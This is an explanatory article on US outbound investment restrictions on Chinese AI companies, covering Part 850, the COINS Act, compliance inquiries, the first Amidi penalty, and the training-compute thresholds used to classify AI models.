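# Outbound Investment Restrictions on AI: A Financial Limit That Congress Authorized

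## What are outbound investment restrictions, and why does their legal basis matter?

Outbound investment restrictions are legal limits on what a country's citizens and companies may invest in abroad. The United States has applied them to artificial intelligence since January 2, 2025, when the Treasury Department's Outbound Investment Security Program (the outbound program) took effect. The program bans some American investments in Chinese companies that work on AI, chips or quantum technology, and requires investors to report others. On October 22, 2026, Treasury proposed a much broader version that would ban investment in covered companies that develop any kind of AI system and would add biotechnology to the covered sectors, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Treasury calls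 AI "super intelligence" in the proposal, using President Trump's favored term, according to ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

An outbound investment is capital that an investor puts into another country to buy or build something, such as shares in a start-up, a factory or half of a joint venture. American firms have invested in China in all these ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists research centers, production plants and joint ventures with the Chinese government among the results.

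Suppose a venture capital fund in California wants to buy a tenth of a start-up in Hangzhou that trains language models. Under the present regulations, known as Part 850 after their place in the federal code, the fund is a *US person*. The term covers any US citizen or permanent resident, any entity organized under US law (including its foreign branches), and anyone in the United States. China, including Hong Kong and Macau, is currently the only *country of concern*. The start-up is a *covered foreign person* if it has ties to a country of concern and engages in one of the technology activities that Part 850 lists. Buying shares in a covered foreign person is a *covered transaction*, and so is forming a joint venture with it or making it certain loans that carry rights like a shareholder's.

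Part 850 bans the deal if the start-up's work falls in the class that Treasury considers most dangerous (a *prohibited transaction*). If the work falls in a less dangerous class, the fund may go ahead, but it must send Treasury the details within 30 days of closing (a *notifiable transaction*). For AI, the class depends on what the system is for and how much computation was used to train it.

### How the program differs from CFIUS and export controls

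The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government committee, reviews a small share of foreign investments in the United States, mostly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreign owner control of an American business. The outbound program also concerns investment and security but covers money moving in the opposite direction, so some people have nicknamed it "reverse CFIUS".

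The nickname "reverse CFIUS" is misleading because CFIUS reviews deals one by one, while the government doesn't approve deals beforehand under the outbound program. *President Biden Issues Executive Order Restricting Outbound Investment in National Security Technologies* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, drew this distinction when the program was still being designed. The California fund must determine for itself whether its deal is banned, reportable or unrestricted. The U.S. Treasury Department warned in *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024) that an investor who skips a reasonable inquiry may be held responsible for whatever the inquiry would have revealed. A House bill proposed a true reverse CFIUS, with case-by-case review, but Congress never enacted it.

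Export controls are a closer comparison. The Commerce Department uses them to restrict who can receive sensitive goods, software and technology, but they do not cover capital. Commerce can refuse to license the export of a chipmaking tool to a Chinese customer, but before 2025 an American fund could still pay Chinese engineers to develop a replacement. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials Previewing Executive Order* (2023), officials called this a "critical gap". According to JD Supra's *U.S. Commerce, Treasury Departments issue reports on pending outbound investment screening regime*, the two departments had already said in reports on the planned program that they aimed to cover investments that export controls, sanctions and related powers did not capture.

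Earlier executive orders also restricted investment in Chinese companies, but they applied to particular companies that the government had named, for instance in defense or surveillance technology. The outbound program is instead based mainly on specified activities. It applies to any company that does them, including start-ups the government has not identified.

### Why restrict money when China has its own?

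American investors bring Chinese start-ups more than money, President Biden argued in the executive order behind the program, the White House's *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023). He listed "intangible benefits": standing and prominence, managerial help, networks of investors and talent, access to markets, and easier access to further finance. These benefits matter to the case for restrictions because China does not lack capital. If American investors brought only money, a ban would mostly change who funded a Chinese start-up.

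The last item on that list partly follows from the first. When a famous Silicon Valley fund buys into an unknown company, other investors take it as a sign that someone competent has examined the business closely, which makes the next round of funding easier to raise. A partner at the fund may then help the company hire a chief engineer or introduce it to its first large customer. ICAS's *Event Summary Outbound Investment EO* records a discussion in which Peter Harrell, a former Biden White House official, said that early-stage American investors offer deep expertise along with their capital, and that the order was mainly about them and much less about investment in large public companies.

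This rationale explains much of the program's design. An American may still buy publicly traded shares in a Chinese AI company, or an index fund that holds them, because buying shares on a stock exchange does not involve mentoring the company. Passive stakes of up to $2 million in a pooled investment fund are also exempt. Several of these exceptions no longer apply if the investor gets rights beyond the ordinary protections of a minority shareholder, because the investor could use those rights to help or influence the company.

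The argument is plausible for a start-up with no reputation and a thin management team, but much weaker for an established company that can recruit and raise money on its own name. The executive order asserts that the mechanism exists without estimating the size of its effect. Some members of Congress hold that ordinary portfolio investment also supports Chinese firms in strategic sectors. If so, the exemption for listed shares leaves a gap in the program. Some American business groups support a narrow program but worry that foreign firms will replace American ones in China. Something similar could happen in venture capital. If a fund in London or Singapore can supply the same introductions and advice, the American ban does the start-up little harm. The program's effect therefore depends largely on how hard American investors are to replace and on whether allied governments adopt similar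 rules. Treasury has sought those governments' cooperation since the program began.

### From statute to regulation

A Treasury official needs legal authority to forbid an investment. In the American system, that authority normally starts with a *statute*, an act of Congress. The President may issue an *executive order* directing how agencies use the powers in a statute, but the order cannot create powers that neither Congress nor the Constitution has given. An agency then writes a *regulation*, the detailed rule that investors must obey, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments. An agency's *mandate* is the set of purposes for which the law lets it use its powers.

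The outbound investment program is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a general statute that isn't specific to AI or venture capital. IEEPA lets the President regulate certain foreign-linked transactions after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. President Biden declared such an emergency on August 9, 2023. He found that the threat was the progress of countries of concern in technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and that some American investments risked making it worse. He told the Treasury Secretary to write rules. Treasury received 60 comment letters on its first outline and over 40 on its full draft, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which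 contains Part 850.

In December 2025, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) added a second chain of legal authority. It gives Treasury direct power over outbound investment, with no emergency needed. Two more law-firm briefings, Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* and HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), treat this explicit statutory authority as a central change. Investors' day-to-day obligations have not changed yet, because Part 850 stays in force until Treasury finishes its replacement, Part 851.

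The new legal basis makes the program harder to end. A President can revoke an executive order at any time, and an emergency under IEEPA lapses unless the President renews it every year, as Biden did with this one in August 2024. The Trump administration spent part of 2025 reviewing whether the order's controls were adequate, and it could lawfully have dropped them. Under the COINS Act, the program lasts seven years unless Congress ends it sooner. The statute also makes the program easier to defend in court. Lawyers dispute how far emergency powers reach, and a judge who thought IEEPA did not cover venture capital would have had reason to strike down Part 850.

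The legal basis also limits what an agency may do with its power. For example, WilmerHale notes that the COINS Act does not expressly name biotechnology among the covered sectors, so Treasury has to base its proposed biotechnology ban on the more general powers that Congress granted. An investor who wanted to fight that part of the rule would start by questioning whether those powers cover it. The merits of the ban as policy would not settle that question.

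### Two reasons to limit finance

A *security-based restraint* limits finance because of what the funded technology could do in an adversary's hands. One example is the ban on investing in a Chinese company that builds AI for military use. The ban applies whether or not the investment would make money, and a successful company would worry Treasury more than a failing one. Officials told reporters in 2023 that the order restricting such investments was "a national security action, not an economic one". The Chinese Foreign Ministry rejected that description and called the order "deglobalization and a move to phase China out".

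A *stability-based restraint* limits finance because of the losses it could cause to banks or the financial system. For example, federal law generally stops a national bank from lending more than 15 percent of its capital and surplus to a single borrower, unless good collateral secures the extra amount. This limit protects the bank from one large default. It is the same for a data-center developer and a chain of bakeries, regardless of how they use the money.

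A loan to an AI company could be financially safe but fund a dangerous laboratory, fund a harmless laboratory but be financially reckless, or raise both concerns. An agency whose mandate covers financial losses therefore cannot simply borrow the reasoning of the outbound program. Congress wrote the COINS Act for national security and foreign policy, and the authority it grants covers only certain investments connected with countries of concern.

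### Timeline

Proposals to restrict outbound investment predate the AI boom. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress considered outbound provisions for its 2018 investment law but weakened or removed them, partly because of pressure from business, and tightened export controls instead. Most of the later dates come from the U.S. Treasury Department's October proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), and an analysis of it by the research firm Rhodium Group, *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026).

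- **From 2016:** Members of Congress seek ways to address the risks of some American investment in China.
- **August 2018:** The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act strengthens CFIUS but leaves out outbound review.
- **August 2022:** The CHIPS Act, a semiconductor subsidy law, passes without a proposed outbound review mechanism.
- **July 2023:** The Senate votes 91 to 6 for a reporting requirement without bans, which does not become law.
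- **August 9, 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14105 under IEEPA.
- **October 28, 2024:** Treasury issues the final Part 850 regulations.
- **January 2, 2025:** Part 850 takes effect.
- **December 18, 2025:** President Trump signs the COINS Act as part of the annual defense bill.
- **October 22, 2026:** Treasury proposes Part 851.
- **December 7, 2026:** Public comments on the proposal are due.
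- **March 13, 2027:** The final rule is due, 450 days after the COINS Act became law.

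## How does the US program decide whether an investment is allowed?

Investors have to apply the definitions in Part 850 themselves to decide whether a deal is allowed, and the U.S. Treasury Department can penalize an investor who reaches the wrong answer. When Treasury issued the rules, it said it did not intend to publish a list of covered companies that investors could check.

The investor has to work out whether the rules apply to it, what kind of company and deal are involved, and what it knows or should know about both. It then checks the exceptions. If none applies, the company's activities determine whether the deal is banned or must be reported.

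In a hypothetical deal, a California venture capital firm manages a Cayman Islands fund that wants to pay $3 million for 10 percent of a start-up building an AI system to steer warehouse robots. The start-up is incorporated and headquartered in Singapore, but its two founders, who together own 55 percent of it, are Chinese citizens. Neither the fund nor the start-up is legally organized in the United States or China.

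### Who has to follow the rules

The Cayman fund is not a US person, but the rules reach it through the California firm, which is. Under Part 850, which the U.S. Treasury Department published in November 2024, a foreign entity is a *controlled foreign entity* if a US person is its *parent*. A US person is a parent if it holds more than half of the entity's votes or of the voting power on its board, is its general partner or managing member, or, for a pooled investment fund, is its investment adviser. The California firm advises the Cayman fund, so it is the parent even if it invested none of its own money.

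The rules also count votes held through chains of companies. Suppose an American company has 60 percent of the votes in a Hong Kong holding company, which has 51 percent of the votes in a Shenzhen fund. Because the American company is the holding company's parent, the rules credit it with the full 51 percent, so it controls the fund. Multiplying the two percentages would give it only 30.6 percent. If it had only 50 percent of the votes in the holding company, it would not be a parent, and the rules would multiply the percentages. It would then have 25.5 percent of the fund's votes, and the fund would fall outside the rules.

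A parent must report any deal by its controlled entity that would be notifiable if a US person made it. It must also take "all reasonable steps" to prevent any deal that would be prohibited. In judging those steps, Treasury considers whether the parent signed compliance agreements with the entity, used its rights as a shareholder, trained staff, set up internal controls and audited them.

A separate rule applies to Americans who work for foreign investors. Suppose a US citizen is a partner at a Singaporean fund that no American controls. She may not use her position to approve a deal that she knows would be prohibited for a US person. Part 850 calls this *knowingly directing* a transaction. The rule covers people with the authority to make investment decisions or take a substantial part in them, such as officers and directors. She can comply by recusing herself, which means making no recommendation,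 not editing or signing the documents, and staying out of negotiations with the company. Her colleagues can then go ahead with the deal. The rule concerns only prohibited deals, so she may lead a notifiable one, and neither she nor the fund has to notify Treasury.

### Which companies count

The robot start-up is a covered foreign person only if it has a tie to China and engages in a listed activity. A company has the tie if it is organized in China, has its headquarters or principal place of business there, or is controlled by the Chinese government. The start-up meets none of these conditions. Under Part 850, however, a company also has the tie, wherever it is registered, if Chinese persons together hold at least 50 percent of its votes, board voting power or equity. The founders are Chinese citizens and are not US citizens or permanent residents, so their 55 percent is enough. Ten unrelated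 Chinese shareholders with 5 percent each would also meet the threshold.

The ownership test reaches one level further down. If the start-up owned half of a Malaysian subsidiary, the subsidiary would count as Chinese too.

Under Part 850, 50 percent Chinese ownership is enough to make a company Chinese, but an American needs more than 50 percent of the votes to become its parent through votes. A company split equally between an American and a Chinese partner is therefore Chinese, and the American's votes do not make it a controlled foreign entity.

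The tie alone does not make a company a covered foreign person, so an American may still buy a restaurant chain in Shanghai. The start-up also develops AI to control robots, which is a listed activity, so it is a covered foreign person.

Part 850 also treats a company as a covered foreign person, whatever its nationality, if it holds shares, a board seat or contractual control in a covered Chinese company and more than half of its own revenue, net income, capital expenditure or operating expenses comes from or through such Chinese companies. Otherwise, an investor could avoid the restrictions by buying shares in a laboratory's owner instead of in the laboratory.

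For example, a holding company in Dubai with $20 million in annual revenue might get $7 million from a Chinese chip designer and $4 million from a Chinese AI laboratory, both of which it partly owns. Together they supply 55 percent of its revenue, which makes the holding company a covered foreign person even though neither supplies half alone. Only companies that contribute at least $50,000 count toward the total. The spending measures matter because a young laboratory may earn nothing while accounting for most of its owner's spending. The investor takes the figures from the latest audited accounts. If there are none, it may use unaudited accounts, then an independent appraisal, and finally a good-faith estimate.

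### Which deals count

The Cayman fund is buying shares, the simplest kind of covered transaction. Part 850 also covers contingent interests such as convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares. Buying the note and converting it are separate covered transactions, so if the deal is notifiable, the investor must file a notice for each. Treasury considered covering only the purchase, which would have reduced paperwork for investors but made it harder for Treasury to see how often such notes were converted into shares.

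The rules do not cover a loan unless it entitles the lender to a share of the borrower's profits, a right to appoint directors, or another right that normally belongs to a shareholder. A bank may accept a covered company's shares as collateral. But if the borrower defaults and the bank takes the shares, it acquires equity, which can be a covered transaction if the bank knew when it made the loan that the collateral was shares in a covered company.

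Part 850 also applies when there is no existing company to buy. An American firm that leases a building in Beijing to set up its own AI laboratory makes a covered transaction if it knows or plans that the laboratory will do listed work. So does a firm that forms a joint venture with a Chinese partner for such work, even if the venture is in a third country.

Part 850 treats investors in a fund differently depending on whether the fund itself has to obey the rules. A *limited partner* supplies money to a fund but does not run it. If an American pension plan is a limited partner in a California fund that buys shares in a Chinese company, Part 850 does not treat the plan as the buyer, because the fund is itself a US person and has to obey the rules. A London fund may not have to obey them, so the plan's stake in that fund can be a covered transaction if the plan knows that the fund will probably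 invest in Chinese chip, quantum or AI companies, and the fund then makes a deal that the rules would cover if an American made it.

Technology licenses, consulting agreements and procurement contracts are not covered transactions unless someone uses them to evade the rules. This fits poorly with the program's rationale, because an American who advises a Chinese laboratory for a fee may give it the same managerial help as an American shareholder whose investment is covered.

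### What the investor has to find out

Most of these definitions apply only if the investor knows the relevant facts, but Part 850 defines knowledge broadly. It includes actual knowledge, awareness that a fact is highly probable, and "reason to know". Reason to know can extend to facts that a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" before the deal would have uncovered.

For the robot deal, the California firm would ask the start-up who owns it, what its system does and who its customers are. It would try to get warranties in the contract, which are promises that the answers are true. It would then check the answers against public information and commercial databases, and seek relevant non-public information. When Treasury judges an inquiry, it considers all of these efforts, whether the investor deliberately avoided learning something, and whether there were warning signs, such as an evasive reply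 or a refusal to give a warranty.

Suppose the founders say that all their customers are retailers, but a Chinese procurement website lists a contract to adapt the robots for an army weapons depot. The firm asks about the contract and gets no answer. If it then relies on the founders' warranty and lets the fund close the deal, it has a weak defense, because Treasury considers all the facts, including whether the investor's other information agreed with the public record.

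An investor may also make a proper inquiry and learn only after closing of facts that would have made the deal notifiable or prohibited. It then has 30 days from gaining actual knowledge to notify Treasury. The notice must explain why the investor did not know earlier and what checks it made. Filing does not protect the investor, since Treasury can still conclude that it had the knowledge all along. The notice also may not count as a voluntary self-disclosure, which would weigh in the investor's favor, because the rules already required it.

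Treasury expected about 318 potentially covered deals a year. It estimated that each would require 10 hours to understand the rules, up to 40 for extra checks and record-keeping, and 50 to prepare a notice, at $221 to $290 an hour. At the upper end, this comes to $29,000 a deal, or about $9.2 million a year across all investors. A cost of $29,000 is small compared with a typical venture capital investment, but Part 850 sets no minimum size for a direct purchase of shares, so a very small deal can require the same work.

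### The exceptions

An exception takes a deal out of both the ban and the reporting duty. The investor applies it without asking anyone.

The broadest exception covers publicly traded shares and index funds. It applies to securities traded on an exchange or over the counter in any country, so an American can buy a Chinese AI company's stock in Hong Kong as well as in New York. Derivatives also qualify if they give no right to acquire equity or covered assets.

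The $2 million limit for a limited partner includes money it invests alongside the fund through other vehicles. A limited partner can commit more if it gets a binding contractual assurance that the fund will not use the partner's capital for a deal that would be prohibited or notifiable for an American. A pension plan that wants to put $50 million into a London fund would need such an assurance if the fund was likely to buy into Chinese AI companies.

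An investor can have certain defensive minority shareholder protections without losing these exceptions. They include the power to block a sale of substantially all the company's assets, the power to stop the company from guaranteeing the majority owners' debts, and the right to buy more shares when the company issues new ones, so that the investor's percentage does not fall. They do not include the right to choose a director, so an American who buys listed shares and negotiates a board seat would probably lose the exception.

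Other exceptions address problems of fairness or practicality. An American may buy out all of a company's Chinese owners if the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards. A US parent may keep funding listed work that its controlled foreign entity was already doing before January 2, 2025, and an investor may make payments under a binding commitment from before that date. An engineer at a Chinese AI company may accept stock as part of her salary. Treasury can also except some deals involving countries with comparable controls.

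None of this helps the California firm. The start-up is private, the investment is new, and the $2 million limit applies to a limited partner's stake in a fund, not to a fund's purchase of shares in a company.

The firm could still ask for a *national-interest exemption*. Unlike an exception, an exemption requires a decision by Treasury, which makes it the one part of the program that resembles case-by-case approval. The applicant must explain how the deal would affect the national interest. Treasury consults the Commerce and State Departments and other agencies as appropriate. It may consider critical supply chains, production for national defense, American technological leadership, and how blocking the investment would affect national security, and it can attach binding conditions. An exemption is valid only if it is in writing and signed by the assistant secretary or deputy assistant secretary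 for investment security.

### Prohibited or notifiable

No exception applies, so the outcome depends on what the start-up does. AI for controlling robots is in the notifiable class, so the Cayman fund may buy the shares, but the California firm must report the purchase. The much broader ban that Treasury proposed in October 2026 could prohibit the purchase.

Two other facts could turn this notifiable deal into a prohibited one under the present rules. The first is the army contract. If the start-up intends its system for a military use, the deal is banned, and the California firm must take all reasonable steps to stop the fund from investing. The second is whether the start-up appears on certain government lists. If it does, any listed activity, however minor, puts it in the prohibited class. This is the only part of the inquiry that is mostly a matter of looking up the answer. The lists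 include the Commerce Department's Entity List of companies that face export restrictions, its list of military end users, and Treasury's main sanctions list.

If the deal stays notifiable, the 30 days begin when the fund first acquires any interest in the start-up. The notice describes the investor's corporate structure, the price and commercial reason for the deal, the stake and board seats acquired, and the start-up's managers, listed activities and known customers. The chief executive or an authorized deputy certifies that it is accurate, with criminal penalties for knowing falsehoods, and the firm keeps the supporting documents for ten years. Treasury may ask questions, but the firm may hear nothing back except an electronic acknowledgment. The notices mainly serve to inform the government, and Treasury wants to use them to track where American money is going and decide whether to change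 the rules.

### The first penalty

The first company Treasury penalized, Amidi, LLC, had failed to file a notice for a deal that was itself legal. Amidi is an American company and the parent of the start-up accelerator Plug and Play Tech Center. On April 19, 2025, less than four months after the program began, a Chinese fund that was an Amidi subsidiary invested about $92,478 in Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, known as Noematrix. According to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), Noematrix is a private company working on robotics and "embodied" AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical machine.

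The deal was structured like the robot deal above. The Chinese fund was not a US person, but it was Amidi's controlled foreign entity, so Amidi had to notify Treasury and did not. If the investment closed on April 19, the notice was due by May 19. Treasury found the deal through its regular compliance and market monitoring. It has not named the listed activity that made the deal notifiable, but it was probably AI for controlling robots, since that category applies however little computation the developer used.

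Treasury fined Amidi $200,000 in July 2026 and announced the penalty on October 7, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's briefing *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026). Treasury's *Enforcement* page listed no other action under the program at the end of November 2026.

The fine was more than twice the investment but well below the legal maximum. Under IEEPA, Treasury may impose a civil penalty of up to twice the transaction's value or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. Twice the value of Amidi's transaction was $184,956. The fixed sum normally rises with inflation every January, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) set it at $377,700 through January 14, 2026.

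The government did not adjust the maximum penalty for inflation in 2026 because the adjustment required consumer-price data for October 2025, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not produce during the government shutdown. Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts in a memorandum of April 17, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. The maximum in July was still $377,700, and Amidi paid about 53 percent of that amount.

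The fixed sum is the maximum fine for any deal below $188,850. Above that, the maximum rises with the size of the deal, so an investor who failed to report a $50 million purchase could be fined up to $100 million. Without the fixed sum, Treasury could not have fined Amidi as much as it did.

Treasury did not explain in its summary of the case how it arrived at $200,000. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) lists the factors Treasury may weigh, including harm to national security, whether the violation was careless or deliberate, any attempt at concealment, the seniority of the people who knew or should have known, and the investor's compliance system. An investor can also improve its position by reporting itself, cooperating and correcting the violation. Treasury gives less weight to disclosure of something it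 has already discovered, so the investor may have lost one chance at a lower fine because Treasury detected the Noematrix deal itself. The guidance also allows Treasury to impose no penalty, which suggests that it wanted to make a point by penalizing a deal this small.

Treasury estimates that preparing a notice costs about $11,000 to $14,500. An investor who considered only money and expected a $200,000 fine if caught would save by not filing unless the chance of a penalty was above roughly 6 or 7 percent. This calculation leaves out reputation and criminal penalties, which for a willful violation can include a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Even so, the incentive to report small deals depends heavily on how likely Treasury is to find them, which cannot be determined from a single case.

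The penalty left the investment in place. Treasury's power to force an investor to give up a stake applies to prohibited transactions, and the Noematrix deal was only notifiable. If Amidi had filed on time, its fund could have made the same investment without a penalty.

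## Why did the rule measure AI by training compute, and why may that measure go?

Part 850 restricts investment in an AI company based on its system's purpose and *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the system. Purpose alone probably decided the Noematrix case. A general-purpose model such as a chatbot has no single purpose, so the result usually depends on its training compute. In October 2026 Treasury proposed dropping both tests and banning investment in any covered company that develops an AI system.

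### The tests now in force

Part 850 begins with a wide definition. An AI system is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set for it. The term also covers software, hardware and tools that run even partly on such a system. A spam filter qualifies. Few investors have had to worry about spam filters, though, because an AI system brings its developer into the program only if it also meets one of these tests:

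| Feature of the AI system | Notice required | Investment banned |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Design suits such a use, but not exclusively | Design serves only such a use, or the developer intends one |
| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control | Developer intends such a use | No ban on this ground |
| Training compute, any data | Above 10²³ operations | Above 10²⁵ operations |
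| Training compute, mainly biological sequence data | Above 10²³ operations | Above 10²⁴ operations |

Meeting one test is enough, and a ban overrides a notice requirement. Military use includes choosing targets for weapons, simulating combat and managing military supplies. LexBlog lists surveillance examples from the 2024 draft, including image recognition, location tracking and mining text, audio or video. Digital forensics tools recover evidence from phones and computers, and penetration testing means attacking a computer system with permission to find its weaknesses.

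Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs camera software that can follow one person across a city, but plans to sell it only to shopping malls for counting visitors. The design suits mass surveillance but also has other uses, so an American investor must notify Treasury. If the company intends to sell the same software to the police for watching residents, Part 850 bans the investment. The investor therefore has to find out what the developer intends, and a developer that wants American money has a reason to play down any plans for surveillance.

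Biological sequence data record the order of the building blocks in DNA, RNA or proteins. A model trained mainly on such data might help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and useful biological models need much less computation than leading chatbots. This is probably why the rule sets a lower computation threshold for banning investment in companies that develop them. Evo 2, a DNA model that the American nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If a private Chinese company had built it, an American could not invest in that company, whereas investing in the developer of a language model trained with the same amount of computation would require only a notice.

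### How to estimate training compute

Nobody needs to count the operations one at a time. A language model consists of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from *tokens*, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. A common estimate needs only those two quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Two come from processing the token, when the model multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a running total. Roughly four more come from working backward through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error. The estimate leaves out some smaller computations, mainly those that relate each token to the others around it.

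"Active" matters because many recent models divide their parameters among sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them, a design called *mixture of experts*. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

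This is 33 times the notice threshold and a third of the ban threshold, so on compute alone an investment in the developer would be notifiable. An investor who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10²⁵ and conclude that Part 850 banned the deal.

The same sum works for GLM-5, which the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released in February 2026. Z.ai reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens:

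6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2.85 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Training compute makes no difference to whether an American may invest in Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5. The model took about twice as much computation as DeepSeek-V3 and still falls in the notice band, but a private investment in Z.ai would be illegal because the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List in January 2025. An American can still buy Z.ai's shares on the Hong Kong exchange, where the company has traded since January 2026, under the exception for publicly traded securities.

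These calculations classify models but do not show that any American funded the developers. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early work.

Neither model is far below the ban's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 34 trillion tokens would exceed it.

### How Treasury settled on two levels

When the U.S. Treasury Department issued Part 850, it explained that President Biden's order had told it to reserve the ban for technologies that pose a "particularly acute" threat. Purpose can distinguish a targeting system from a translation app, but it is a poor test for a large general model, which might draft advertisements for one customer and help another plan a cyberattack. Training compute gave Treasury a rough measure of how capable such a model was likely to be, whatever its developer said about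 its purpose.

Treasury's full draft, published in June 2024, offered alternative AI thresholds and asked for comments. The level for notice was lower than the level for a ban. LexBlog's summary lists 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ among the levels under consideration. The highest of these is a hundred times the lowest, so the choice would decide whether the rule covered many Chinese developers or only a few.

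Many commenters asked Treasury for clearer definitions or a lighter burden, while one endorsed denying companies that threaten national security any access to American investors and capital markets. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, objected that the definition of AI was too broad. USCBC (2024) asked Treasury to exclude software, hardware and tools that only operate "in whole or in part" with a covered AI system, but Treasury kept them in the definition.

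The final thresholds set a broad reporting requirement and a narrow ban. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its leading model of 2020, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations. When Treasury adopted the notice threshold, this four-year-old model already exceeded it. The ban started much higher, at 10²⁵ operations, but the largest models of the time exceeded that too. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the biggest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. The EU's AI Act uses the same 10²⁵ threshold, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

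This arrangement fits Treasury's stated aims for the whole rule, which were definitions that investors could apply, few unintended consequences and no easy loopholes. A low threshold for requiring notice would let Treasury watch a large part of the Chinese industry, while a high threshold for a ban would limit the most burdensome restriction to developers near the frontier.

### What training compute leaves out

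Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations when Part 850 came into force in January 2025 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ two years later. The plausible range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, but even at 14 months the figure would fall to about 3 × 10²⁴. At either rate, a developer could match a model from the banned class and still be in the notice band.

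A developer can also benefit from someone else's training through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its reasoning model R1, to retrain smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. If each example contained 10,000 tokens, one pass through all of them would take a 32-billion-parameter model about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one sixty-fifth of the notice level. The original developer had already used far more computation to train the smaller model, and DeepSeek had used even more to train R1. Part 850 does not specify how much of that earlier computation counts toward its thresholds.

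Another weakness of the compute measure is that a small amount of further training can make a model much more capable, as R1 shows. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek reported about 147,000 chip-hours for this, against 2.79 million for V3. The extra training turned an ordinary chatbot model into one of the strongest reasoning models then available. It probably counts under Part 850, but at 5 percent of the original it could hardly move a model across a threshold. The simple formula leaves it out entirely because it covers only the main training run.

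Training compute does not include the computation used when people run a model. The model can work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best result. A user with many chips can therefore get much better answers from the model without increasing its training compute.

### Can an investor check the figure?

Anyone can count a model's parameters if the developer publishes its weights, the file that contains them all. But the finished model does not contain a reliable record of how many tokens it was trained on, so an outsider normally has to take the developer's word for that number.

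Some developers disclose too little for outsiders to estimate which side of the compute threshold a model falls on. Alibaba announced in September 2025 that Qwen3-Max had more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but it did not publish the number of active parameters. Training would have taken 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations with 40 billion active parameters and 1.08 × 10²⁵ with 50 billion. The classification changes at about 46 billion.

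An investor in a private company can ask for evidence such as cloud bills or records of how many chips ran for how long. It can also seek a warranty that the company's models are below a threshold. Such a warranty would be one of the key factors in how Treasury views the investor's inquiry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Outbound Investment Regulations to Take Effect on January 2, 2025* (2024). A warranty may protect the investor from a penalty, but Treasury learns little about the model from it if the company has miscounted or lied.

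Timing makes this harder because start-ups often raise money to pay for their next training run. At that point the investor can examine only the company's existing models and its training plans, and those plans can change after the money arrives.

### The case for keeping a number

Some of these objections are weaker than they seem. The thresholds are so far apart that most estimates can be rough. DeepSeek-V3's true figure would have to be three times the estimate to reach the threshold for a ban, or less than 1/33 of it to fall below the threshold for a notice. A dispute over a few trillion tokens matters for Qwen3-Max because that model is close to a threshold, but it would not matter for most companies.

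A published number also lets an investor predict how the rule will apply. Two law firms with the same technical records should reach the same answer, but they could easily disagree about whether a model is "advanced" or what its developer intends. A Chinese founder can know what the company's size means for a deal before seeking American money. Treasury cannot quietly treat a favored investor's deal as less advanced than an identical one.

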